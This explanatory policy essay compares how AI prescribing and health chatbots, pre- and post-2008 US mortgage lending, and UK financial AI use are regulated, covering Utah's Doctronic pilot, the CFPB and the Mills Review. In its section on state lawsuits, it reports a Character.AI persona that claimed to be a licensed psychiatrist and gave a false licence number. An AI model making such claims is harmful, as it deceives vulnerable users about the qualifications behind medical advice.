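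In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board, which advises the licensing division, signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement and that nobody had consulted the board. The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointed out that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The board now has a working group that comments on new proposals.

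In *Outrage of the Month*, a column for the consumer group Public Citizen, Steinbrook (2026) argues that medical boards should make these decisions instead of commerce departments. A board knows more about patients, and the AI office must foster innovation as well as protect the public. But a board of doctors also has an interest in keeping work for doctors, and few boards could test software themselves.

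### The case for state authority

Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of medical practice, which the states regulate. The FDA already leaves off-label prescribing to doctors. Renewing a prescription after asking a patient some questions seems closer to what a doctor does than to what a pacemaker does. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, makes a similar comparison, although he criticises the pilot. He thinks FDA review suits software with one narrow task, such as reading a scan, better than a model that can interpret laboratory results, set doses and counsel patients.

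Daniel Zinsmaster, a health lawyer interviewed for *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026), said the FDA has also deferred to states in the past when state law authorised something.

### The case for federal authority

Under federal law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Bressman concludes from FDA guidance that Doctronic's tool, as used in Utah, qualifies as one. If he is right, the company would ordinarily need the FDA's permission before offering the tool, even in a pilot.

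Congress narrowed the definition in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. Software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It makes its recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software.

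A program that warns a doctor about a drug interaction and cites the evidence can meet all four criteria for the exemption. Doctronic's software fails the last two once it sends a renewal straight to a pharmacy. It has a better claim to the exemption in the first stage, when a physician approves each renewal.

Prescription law raises a separate problem. Federal law prohibits pharmacies from dispensing a prescription drug without a valid prescription, which must come from a "practitioner licensed by law". Sara Gerke, a law professor who co-wrote a paper on the pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, told the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign news bureau that this phrase plainly means a licensed human.

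Utah has not licensed the software. Its AI office says an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession". The office relies instead on the physician whose name goes on every prescription. That reasoning is good in the first stage but weaker later, when the physician only sets the protocol that the software follows and reviews some or all of its decisions afterwards. Doctors already let nurses and pharmacists renew prescriptions under written protocols, which supports Utah's case, but they have their own licences.

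Prescribing software could be both a medical device and part of medical practice. Chris Robertson, a professor of law and public health, told Payne that a product can take on a doctor's work and still be a device. For example, a hospital's X-ray machine needs federal clearance, and the radiologist who uses it needs a state licence. Based on the wording of the statutes, the case for federal oversight looks stronger. But private citizens cannot enforce the federal drug and device law, so the question may not reach a court while the FDA refrains from enforcing it.

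Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told Payne that the waiver "has no bearing on the applicability of federal laws, including FDA regulation". Zinsmaster said the FDA had declined to comment because the pilot fell outside the agency's purview. Utah therefore left the federal question to the FDA, which apparently regarded the pilot as a state matter.

### The FDA's response

In July 2026 the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots but wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

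The FDA had, however, cleared a more cautious use of the same kind of technology. The law firm Steptoe describes a diabetes app that the agency cleared in December 2025 and that its maker, UpDoc, announced the following June. Patients talk to a language model about their insulin, but a fixed algorithm calculates each change in dose under a plan set by their own doctor. UpDoc calls it the first cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. The FDA could review the app as it would a drug-dose calculator, since the model does not make the medical decision.

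In August the FDA sought advice on products in which the model does more, publishing a discussion paper on the benefits and "unique risks" of generative AI in patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this scheme in principle. Under it, Doctronic's software would be classed as more independent as physicians became less involved, while the harm from a wrong renewal would stay the same.

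Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that organisations of healthcare providers want the agency to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's maker is best placed to evaluate it. Utah, by contrast, puts a doctor's name on each prescription, though it also holds the company responsible. The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's (2026) *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. The agency's discussion paper is not binding, so Utah's pilots can continue while the agency decides.

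### Health advice from general chatbots

Many more people get health advice from products not sold for that purpose. PYMNTS reports that over 40 million people use ChatGPT for health questions every day, about 70% of them outside clinic hours. Steptoe cites OpenAI's own count that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. By May 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,430 devices that use AI, but none for mental health.

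These chatbots generally fall outside FDA review because the agency judges a product's intended use mainly from how the company describes and promotes it. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, so a person who asks it how much insulin to take has chosen the medical use. The Cures Act also exempts software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, which gives companies a reason to describe a product as "wellness".

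UpDoc therefore needed clearance for an app whose language model plays no part in dosing decisions, while a general chatbot can answer the same insulin question without review. A company can avoid regulation by claiming less for its product, even if people use it in the same way.

OpenAI knows about the health use, and the FDA could try to treat that knowledge as evidence of intent. But companies that run search engines or publish medical encyclopaedias also know why people consult their products. If knowledge were enough to show intent, the FDA would have to review a large share of ordinary publishing.

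### State bans and lawsuits

States have used their power over the professions to fill part of the regulatory gap. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for administrative work, but it may not make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Rhode Island passed a ban in June 2026. Utah's milder 2025 rule requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal information. Intended use remains a problem, because a law about therapy services applies more easily to an app sold as a therapist than to a general chatbot that someone confides in.

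On 5 May 2026 Pennsylvania and its medical board used an older law to sue Character.AI, whose users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. A state investigator had searched the site for "psychiatry" and found "Emilie", a character with about 45,000 user interactions. When the investigator mentioned feeling sad and tired, Emilie suggested depression, claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. The state calls this unlicensed practice of medicine and wants a court order to stop it.

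The company replied that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. A user had written the character, and Randi Seigel, another lawyer whom Payne interviewed, said this raises the question of how closely a developer must police what users make. The suit doesn't depend on whether the chatbot is a medical device, because pretending to hold a licence can be illegal in itself. For the same reason, a similar suit would be much harder to bring against a chatbot that gives the same bad advice without claiming to be a doctor.

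Product-liability suits can cover more of the harm. About a dozen cases over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental-health harms are now in a single proceeding in San Francisco. Liability generally depends on whether a maker could have foreseen a use, a broader test than whether it intended one. But the plaintiffs must show that the chatbot's design caused the harm, which is difficult when someone was already ill. The Federal Trade Commission has also ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to supply information.

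### Proposals to license clinical AI

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would amend federal law so that software could count as a practitioner and prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved or cleared it as a device. This would settle the dispute over the word "practitioner" and stop a state from going ahead alone, as Utah has done. But the bill does not define competent prescribing by software, and as of April 2026 it had not left committee. Bressman sees the bill as a sign that current law is at least unsettled, though legislators sometimes write bills to confirm what they think the law already allows.

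Idaho's House Bill 945 and Iowa's HSB 766 would have the states license autonomous AI providers and require audits. A state could suspend a licence, and licensing would be more durable than Utah's temporary promise not to enforce a rule. A licence might also satisfy the federal phrase "licensed by law", but it would not exempt the software from device law. Each state would also have to judge the same program separately. States judge doctors separately too, but Bressman points out that they rely on common national standards for medical training, and AI has no equivalent.

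Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a national alternative in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department, paid for by fees from developers. Bergman explained the procedure to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania:

1. The software scores at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the national medical licensing exam, and passes any relevant specialist exams.
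2. It works under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians review a set number of its cases.
3. It receives a licence for defined tasks in a particular setting, which it must renew every year or two.

States would have to accept federal certification but would keep control over scope of practice, supervision, enforcement and insurance coverage. Supporters think this could help treat more patients where doctors are scarce, without fifty states each testing the same product. But the certifying office would need a new statute, and if it certified faulty software, no state could reject that software as incompetent.

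The exams are the weakest part of the plan. Bressman also favours licensing AI, but he argues that a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful test, because a model can do well on one and still invent facts or give in when a patient pushes for the wrong drug. Regulators would learn more from the supervised period, if it were long enough to catch rare errors.

Good results in one clinic may not carry over to another, so Bergman wants each health system to test clinical AI locally. He cites a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, as a warning that a vendor's good results do not guarantee the same for a hospital's own patients. But his example of a place that needs clinical AI is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors, and such a centre would struggle to run that test.

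## American mortgages before and after 2008

Before 2008, American mortgages had no real equivalent to the federal regulators that oversee cars and medicines as products. Several federal agencies and the states supervised the firms that sold home loans, and the rules depended mostly on the kind of firm. Federal law required lenders to disclose a loan's cost but did little to limit its design.

This mattered most for subprime loans, which lenders sold at higher interest rates to people with weak credit records. A common type charged a low rate for two years and a much higher one afterwards. Many lenders did not check whether borrowers could afford the later payments. They expected to sell the loans to investors, and borrowers in trouble could usually refinance as long as house prices kept rising. When prices fell, defaults spread, and losses on securities built from these loans helped cause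 the financial crisis.

### Who supervised the sellers

Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, describe "a complex web" of national and local regulators.

| Seller | Supervisor | Did state lending laws apply? |
|---|---|---|
| National banks and their subsidiaries | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Mostly not, after February 2004 |
| Federal thrifts (savings institutions) and their subsidiaries | Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Mostly not, after 1996 |
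| State-chartered banks | The state, with the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Yes, though some states let their banks match the federal exemptions |
| Independent mortgage companies | States, with limited federal roles for the housing department and the Federal Trade Commission | Yes |
| Mortgage brokers | States | Yes |

Homeowners with the same loan could have different legal protection depending on whether they borrowed from a national bank or an independent company. A lender could also change its supervisor by changing its charter. In 2007 Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, moved its bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Both agencies drew their budgets from fees paid by the institutions they supervised, so each had a reason to please them.

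Brokers had the lightest supervision. A broker found a lender for the borrower and took a commission, which was often larger if the loan had a higher interest rate. The broker usually lost nothing if the borrower defaulted. State licensing standards varied widely, and no federal agency routinely examined brokers.

### The Federal Reserve's power over all lenders

In the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 (HOEPA), Congress had directed the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to prohibit unfair or deceptive practices in mortgage lending generally. This gave the Federal Reserve the power to write a common rule for every lender, whatever its charter. HOEPA also restricted the terms of loans with very high interest or fees, but those restrictions did not cover loans for buying a home, and lenders could avoid them by pricing just below the thresholds. Ding and colleagues report that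 lenders made virtually no loans above the thresholds in the years the study covered.

The Federal Reserve made very little use of its power to regulate mortgage lending. It fined Citigroup $70 million for lending violations in 2004 but "only minimally revised the rules", according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis. Its officials worried that broad prohibitions would also stop legitimate loans. In July 2008 it required lenders to verify that borrowers could repay higher-priced mortgages. By the time the rule took effect, in October 2009, the subprime market had collapsed.

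The Commission concluded in 2011 that the crisis was avoidable. HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* quotes its judgement that the failure to set prudent lending standards was "pivotal" and that the Federal Reserve was "the one entity empowered to do so". Four of the ten commissioners dissented. Three put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble, and the fourth blamed government housing policy. Their objections make it doubtful that a lending rule alone would have prevented the crisis, but it could have stopped many of the worst loans. The Federal Reserve, like the regulators of the New England Compounding Center, did not need a new law to act.

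### The 2004 preemption

Some states acted where the Federal Reserve had not. North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory lending in 1999, and many others followed. The stronger laws covered more loans than HOEPA did and restricted features such as balloon payments (large sums due at the end of a loan) and penalties for early repayment. Some also required lenders to check that the borrower could repay.

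The OTS had exempted federal thrifts from state credit laws in 1996. In August 2003 the OCC declared that Georgia's law did not apply to National City Bank or its subprime subsidiary, First Franklin. On 12 February 2004 a general rule exempted all national banks and their subsidiaries from most state mortgage laws. The OCC argued that such laws interfered with powers that federal law gives national banks.

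The OCC still supervised these banks after preemption. But Ding and colleagues note that federal supervisors addressed repayment ability mainly through guidelines, examinations and orders, which were less strict and less visible than the state laws they replaced. In states with strong laws, the share of high-cost loans made by lenders exempt from those laws rose from 16% in 2004 to 46% in 2007. Some of this growth came from lenders changing status, as JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the rule and national banks bought independent mortgage companies.

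### What preemption did to lending and defaults

Because the 2004 rule changed the law for some lenders and not for their competitors, it allowed a before-and-after comparison. Ding and colleagues used about 1.1 million loans made between 2002 and 2006, nearly all of them subprime or one step above it. A loan counted as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. The comparison had three steps:

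1. Before the rule, how did national banks' loans in states with strong laws perform against their loans in other states?
2. How did that difference change for loans made after the rule?
3. How much did it change over the same period for independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law? Ding and colleagues took this as the effect of the local market, and attributed the rest of the change at national banks to preemption.

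They also adjusted for borrowers' credit scores, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, house prices and unemployment.

The effect was clearest for fixed-rate refinancing, where a homeowner replaces an existing mortgage. Before the rule, the odds of default on national banks' loans were 35% lower in states with strong laws than in other states, but afterwards they were only 14% lower. After adjusting for the change at independent companies, Ding and colleagues found that preemption had raised the odds of default by about 20%. If 12% of borrowers would otherwise have defaulted, that increase would raise the share to about 14%.

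Lending changed in the same direction. The odds that a national bank's fixed-rate refinancing loan had risky features rose by about half in states with strong laws, relative to the bank's loans in other states. For independent companies, the odds rose by 18% on the same comparison.

But for adjustable-rate refinancing, the effect on defaults was close to zero, and for home purchases, national banks did no worse than independent companies. State laws were generally weaker for home purchases, so preemption had less to remove there, but this does not explain the result for adjustable-rate refinancing. The journal version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), also finds that default risk rose more among exempt loans, but reports its most robust results for adjustable-rate refinancing. Both versions find that preemption raised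 risk, but they differ on which loans it affected most, so the 20% figure is not a settled estimate.

The data also cover only loans that lenders had sold to private investors, and nearly a quarter of those loans came from California. They leave out any loan that ended in foreclosure or early repayment before December 2006. The method assumes that without the rule, national banks and independent companies would have followed the same trend.

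Di Maggio and Kermani (2015) used the same rule to study the wider economy in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*. They compared counties where national banks had large market shares with counties where they had small ones, and linked the extra lending to a local boom followed by a bust.

Preemption was only one cause of the bad lending. Independent companies' loans defaulted more often than national banks' loans throughout, even though state laws still applied to those companies. The study concludes that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. Proposals to preempt state AI laws have again raised the question of whether states should have that freedom.

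### Warren's case for regulating the loan

Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a different approach in her 2007 essay *Unsafe at Any Rate*. The title echoes *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars, which helped bring about the vehicle safety law of 1966. Warren observed that a family could refinance with a mortgage that had a one-in-five chance of putting them on the street, though nobody can buy a toaster with the same chance of burning down the house. After the sale, a lender could also raise the price of the credit used to buy the toaster, while the seller could not raise the price of the toaster itself.

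Warren thought better disclosure would not solve this, because contracts had grown too long and complicated for most people to compare. Toaster buyers do not need to understand wiring, because a regulator keeps dangerous toasters off the shelves. She proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission to do the same for credit by setting minimum standards for a type of loan, whoever sold it.

In a later article, *Product Safety Regulation as a Model for Financial Services Regulation*, Warren (2008) objected that most financial regulation depended on "the identity of the issuer" and came from agencies mainly responsible for the profitability of the firms they supervised. A product regulator would have no such conflict, and a lender could not escape its rules by changing charter.

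Unlike the danger of a faulty toaster, the danger of a loan depends on who takes it out. A mortgage with low early payments may ruin a retired couple on a fixed income but suit a trainee surgeon. Banning it would protect the couple but deny the surgeon a useful loan. Critics of product rules therefore warn that such rules restrict credit, especially for people with irregular incomes or poor credit records, and may push borrowers towards worse alternatives. Research cited by Ding and colleagues gives this some support, since tighter state restrictions tended to reduce subprime lending. Laws that covered more of the market partly offset the fall, possibly because borrowers felt safer applying.

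The danger of a mortgage, like that of a general-purpose AI model, depends on the user as well as the product. Congress dealt with this by regulating the match between the loan and the borrower.

### One bureau and the ability-to-repay rule

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over consumer-protection powers that seven federal agencies had shared. The CFPB writes rules for both banks and non-banks. It examines large banks and mortgage companies of any size, while existing supervisors still examine smaller banks. Dodd-Frank also narrowed the OCC's power to preempt state law, ended the exemption from state law for national banks' subsidiaries, and let state attorneys general enforce much of the new federal law.

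The CFPB does not approve mortgages before lenders offer them, so in that respect it is closer to NHTSA than to the FDA. Its main mortgage standard is the ability-to-repay rule, which took effect in January 2014 and requires lenders to determine from documented and verified information that the borrower can repay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Ability-to-Repay Rule*, a lender that fails to do so may have to pay damages if the borrower sues. A borrower can also use the failure as a defence against foreclosure, even if the lender has sold the loan.

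The rule gives lenders strong legal protection if they make a "qualified mortgage". Such a loan generally cannot run for more than 30 years, carry high fees or let the debt grow. Under the original rule, the borrower's total monthly debt payments also could not exceed 43% of income. A household earning $5,000 a month could therefore spend $2,150 on debt. If it already paid $350 for a car, its mortgage payment, including property tax and insurance, could be at most $1,800.

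A lender may still offer a riskier type of mortgage, but it then has less protection if a borrower challenges its judgement in court. The lender's legal risk therefore depends on the product, and the rule applies the same test to banks and independent companies. The lender also bears the consequences of a broker's careless work.

### How the rule changed lending

*Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2020) measured the effect of the 43% limit. At first the rule exempted loans that the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy, so the limit mattered mainly for "jumbo" loans, which were too large for them to buy. The study therefore compared jumbo loans above and below the limit, before and after 2014, with smaller loans that the limit did not affect.

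Interest rates on the affected loans rose by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, or $500 to $750 in the first year on a $500,000 mortgage. The rule eliminated 15% of the affected market, and 20% of the remaining borrowers took on less debt. The small rise in rates cannot explain such a large drop in lending, which suggests that some lenders stopped offering these loans.

DeFusco and colleagues then estimated that the limit would have reduced overall defaults only slightly during the housing crisis. *How a rule to protect consumers reduced access to credit*, published by Rice Business at the university where Johnson teaches, attributes this to a "faulty premise" that high debt relative to income strongly predicts default.

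This is good evidence for the critics' objection to the 43% limit, but the study did not test the rest of the rule. Before the crisis, lenders often recorded incomes that nobody had checked, and a limit based on income does little if the income is invented. The loan's design also matters. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which refinancing loans with balloon payments were about 50% more likely to end in foreclosure, and those with early-repayment penalties about 20% more likely. *Why the Ability to Repay Rule Is Vital to Financial Stability* (2020) defends the rule as a protection for the financial system as well as for borrowers. The CFPB has since replaced the 43% limit with a test based mainly on the loan's price, but lenders must still verify income.

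### The CFPB in 2026

The Trump administration suspended most of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) work in early 2025, arguing that financial oversight had become too burdensome and was hurting lending. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in December 2026. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, the CFPB closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It has since started one new case, whereas it used to start between 8 and 56 a year.

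The CFPB's staff fell from 1,748 to 1,069 between January 2025 and July 2026, and the administration wants to reduce it to 556 (Legum, Crosby and Sims, *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*, 2026). A court stopped the administration from making the cuts immediately (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026), and they were on hold in October while the Senate considered a nominee for director. Congress has also cut the CFPB's funding, but the agency's legal powers are unchanged (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *GAO details CFPB reorganization funding cuts and litigation*, 2026).

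Examinations resumed in spring 2026. The CFPB selected roughly 70 companies for the year, about half the usual number, according to *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats* (Gillison, 2026). More than half of the spring examinations ended in an expedited review, meaning that supervisors found at most minor lapses. Such reviews were once rare, because the CFPB picks the companies it considers riskiest. Former officials suspect that examiners are overlooking violations for fear of losing their jobs.

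Mortgages remain one of the CFPB's priorities, but it has said it will concentrate on banks. Independent mortgage companies now make more than half of American home loans, and no other federal agency routinely examines them for consumer protection. The CFPB also plans to do less where states have "ample authority", but it has not defined the phrase or named the firms it means, and it has stopped taking part in joint examinations with the states.

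The 2010 reform stopped federal supervisors from competing for lenders' business, but it also let one change of leadership weaken federal consumer protection across the whole market. Before 2008 the Federal Reserve had likewise been the only agency able to write a rule for every lender, and it had chosen not to. In both cases the agency had enough legal authority, but nobody else could make it act.

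The protections that have lasted are those that someone other than the CFPB can enforce. New York's attorney general brought her own suits against Capital One and the operator of the payment service Zelle after the CFPB abandoned similar ones. Borrowers can still use the ability-to-repay rule in court without the CFPB's help, but the CFPB can rewrite that rule. In June 2026 it sent the White House a draft request for public comment on its mortgage rules. *CFPB to explore mortgage rule changes as RFI heads to OMB* (Nunes, 2026) lists ability-to-repay among the possible subjects.

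## British finance: regulated firms, unregulated AI models

Britain also rebuilt its financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, but it divided the work by aim. One regulator oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and another oversees how financial firms treat their customers. Both have authority over a bank that uses AI, but if the bank bought the model from a technology company, they have no authority over the model's quality and have to work through the bank.

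### Two regulators for the same bank

Until 2013 one body, the Financial Services Authority, supervised both the soundness and the conduct of financial firms. Parliament replaced it with two regulators after the 2008 financial crisis. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of nearly all financial firms, including the large banks that the PRA also supervises, and the soundness of those too small for the PRA.

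Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan and at what price. If the model underestimates how many borrowers will default, the bank could lose money it needs to repay depositors, which concerns the PRA. The FCA would be concerned if the model set higher prices for people who are unlikely to shop around, and one fault could easily cause both problems.

The law requires the PRA and the FCA to coordinate. They must keep a memorandum on how they share the work and review it every year. The PRA needs the FCA's consent before it authorises a new bank, and it can stop the FCA from taking an action that might threaten financial stability. The PRA's chief executive also attends the FCA's board, and the FCA's chief executive attends the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (Mills, 2026, *The Mills Review*).

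This arrangement is much firmer than the one between the FDA and the Massachusetts pharmacy board, which allowed the New England Compounding Center's case to go unresolved for a decade. But coordination helps only where at least one regulator has authority.

### Product governance

The FCA also has rules for passing information between the firm that designs a financial product and the firms that sell it. They came from EU law and have covered investments and insurance since 2018. The Consumer Duty, a broader set of FCA rules, extended the same approach to most other retail products in 2023. The process runs as follows:

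1. The manufacturer, meaning the firm that designs the product, defines a target market and identifies the customers for whom the product is unsuitable.
2. It tests how the product would work for the target market, including in bad conditions.
3. It gives distributors the information they need to understand the product and sell it to the right people.
4. Each distributor works out which of its own customers fit the target market.
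5. Distributors report back on their sales, including sales outside the target market.
6. The manufacturer reviews the product and changes it, or how it is sold, if it is reaching the wrong people.

For example, a bank might design a bond that pays a high return unless share prices fall, and aim it at experienced investors who can afford a loss. If financial advisers report that many of the buyers are pensioners living on their savings, the bank has to act. An American drug company has no comparable source of information, because doctors do not have to tell it when they prescribe off-label.

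The distributor is the weak point, because it earns money from each sale and has little reason to report its own bad sales. The rules still make the maker responsible for stating who should use its product and for finding out who actually uses it.

This process does not cover AI developers. A bank that offers customers a savings chatbot has to define a target market for it, but the company that trained the underlying model does not, because it has not made a financial product. A general-purpose model also has no obvious target market. If the bank finds that the model misstates interest rates, the product governance rules do not require the bank to tell the developer, or the developer to warn other banks. Contracts may require some of this.

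### A bank that buys a model

British regulators have mostly applied existing rules to banks' use of AI, whereas the EU has added specific duties for some systems, such as those that score people's credit. Three sets of rules matter most.

The PRA's model-risk principles took effect in May 2024 for banks, mainly larger ones, that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Such a bank must keep a list of its models and grade them by risk. People who did not build a model must check it, and a named senior manager must be responsible for the whole system. The principles also cover models from outside suppliers. The bank must satisfy itself that the supplier tested the model to the bank's own standards, and must test its own use of the model.

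The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Products must meet customers' needs and offer fair value, and customers must be able to understand what they are buying and get support. A bank is responsible for a misleading chatbot even if another company trained the model.

Under the senior managers regime, regulators can also punish an individual if something goes wrong in their area and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Relying too much on a supplier can count as such a failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a sister company, and many customers then could not use their accounts properly. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank supervised the supplier adequately.

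TSB could have demanded more evidence from a company in its own group. A building society that buys access to a model from Google or OpenAI has much less bargaining power. It can test the model on thousands of its own questions, but it usually cannot inspect the training data or find out why the model fails. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the society has to repeat its tests. Mills warns that checking a model at one point in time does not always deal well with opaque reasoning, invented answers or changes in behaviour.

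A survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024 suggests this problem was already common. About 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% reported a complete one. Outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022.

There is a good case for holding the bank responsible anyway. The bank decides whether to use a model, and it can limit the model to low-risk tasks or have staff check its answers. Strict responsibility gives the bank a reason to buy carefully. Mills reports that no firm asked to change the accountability rules for senior managers, though firms wanted to know how the rules apply to AI.

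The case is weaker for faults that many banks share. Each bank has to test the same model separately, and none can see whether its competitors have the same problem. If a new version of a model starts giving bad advice about debt at ten banks, each may treat it as a small local fault.

In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. The examples cover testing results across groups of customers, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruption, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). They add no new requirements, and firms remain responsible for AI that others supply. The FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information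 and intelligence officer, said that firms' reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. Such reports could help the FCA notice a fault that several banks share.

### Financial guidance from general chatbots

All of these rules apply only when a regulated firm is involved. When someone asks ChatGPT directly whether to move their pension, there may be no such firm.

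The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI might change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. His report came out on 6 July 2026. It drew on 140 written submissions, focus groups and Yonder Consulting's April survey of more than 5,000 people with everyday bank accounts.

About 26% of consumers trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Only 9% use traditional advice, which is often expensive. According to the FCA, one in five, equivalent to 11 million adults, said they would be likely to use AI that acted by itself within goals they had set. This figure is a weak guide to future use, because people do not always do what they tell a survey they would.

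Survey respondents were also asked what someone could do if investment advice from a general-purpose tool went wrong. Only 40% correctly answered that there was no formal route to recourse. A customer of an authorised adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation, but someone who loses money by following the same advice from a chatbot generally cannot. Mills notes that ordinary consumer law may help in some cases.

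A smaller FCA survey in July covered 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments. EconoTimes reports that about 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and that 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, gives a similar figure of 40% for young investors.

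These surveys are good evidence that people use chatbots for financial decisions and misunderstand what protection they have. They do not measure how much money anyone has lost, or whether people would have done better without the chatbot. Someone who could never afford an adviser may get useful help from a chatbot. International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* quotes Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk, who argues that giving everyone "a plausible-sounding chatbot" will not close the advice gap unless the tool understands the client.

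Regulated firms complained to Mills that they are restricted from offering customers personal help, while unregulated companies can have a similar influence on customers without the same duties. British law distinguishes between guidance, which gives information or narrows the options, and regulated advice, which recommends something to a particular person. Between the two is "targeted support", which lets an authorised firm make a suggestion designed for a group of similar customers. A pension company might use this to tell people in their fifties with small pensions that they could be saving too little. A chatbot, by contrast, can read one person's payslips and pension statements and tell that person what to do.

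### The seven recommendations

Mills concluded that the existing framework is sound and does not need replacing. The report describes five roles for the human, ordered by how much the AI does by itself: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. When the human is a consultant, the AI compares mortgages and the human chooses one. When the human is an observer, the AI might switch the mortgage whenever it finds a better rate, while the human watches the results. Mills thinks current rules work well up to the consultant stage and come under growing pressure after it.

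The report makes seven recommendations to the FCA:

1. Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, beginning with a review of general-purpose models outside it.
2. Strengthen coordination with the PRA and with the regulators of competition, data protection and communications, and prepare a joint response to AI incidents that affect many firms.
3. Monitor the move towards more autonomous AI, and explain how the Consumer Duty and senior managers' responsibilities apply to it.
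4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can assess models and systems itself.
5. Develop a framework for AI agents that act for customers, covering their identity, authority and liability.
6. Use AI to help the FCA's own supervisors spot problems across many firms.
7. Develop a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money.

The fourth recommendation comes closest to regulating models as products. Mills argues that the FCA may need to understand how models behave without relying on assessments by banks or developers. The AI Lab would work with developers early and publish what it learned. But under the report's proposal, this work would inform firms and supervisors "without becoming a certification function". The Lab could therefore warn banks about a weakness in a model, but it would not approve models or keep bad ones off the market.

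That is a reasonable limit for a financial regulator, since a model that answers pension questions poorly may translate well. The drawback is that every bank still has to decide for itself whether a model is good enough.

### The perimeter review

Whether a company falls within the FCA's perimeter depends on its activities. A company needs authorisation if it carries on a specified activity as a business, such as advising on investments, whether it is a bank or, in Mills's example, a dentist. The Treasury defines the perimeter, and the FCA can recommend changes.

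In principle this suits AI well, because the law regulates what a company does, whatever technology it uses. A general chatbot is a difficult case because the same conversation can move from explaining what a bond is to recommending one, and the company may earn a subscription fee unrelated to investments. Mills also expects business models to change. If banks start paying a developer to place their products in its answers, the developer's role will look more like a broker's.

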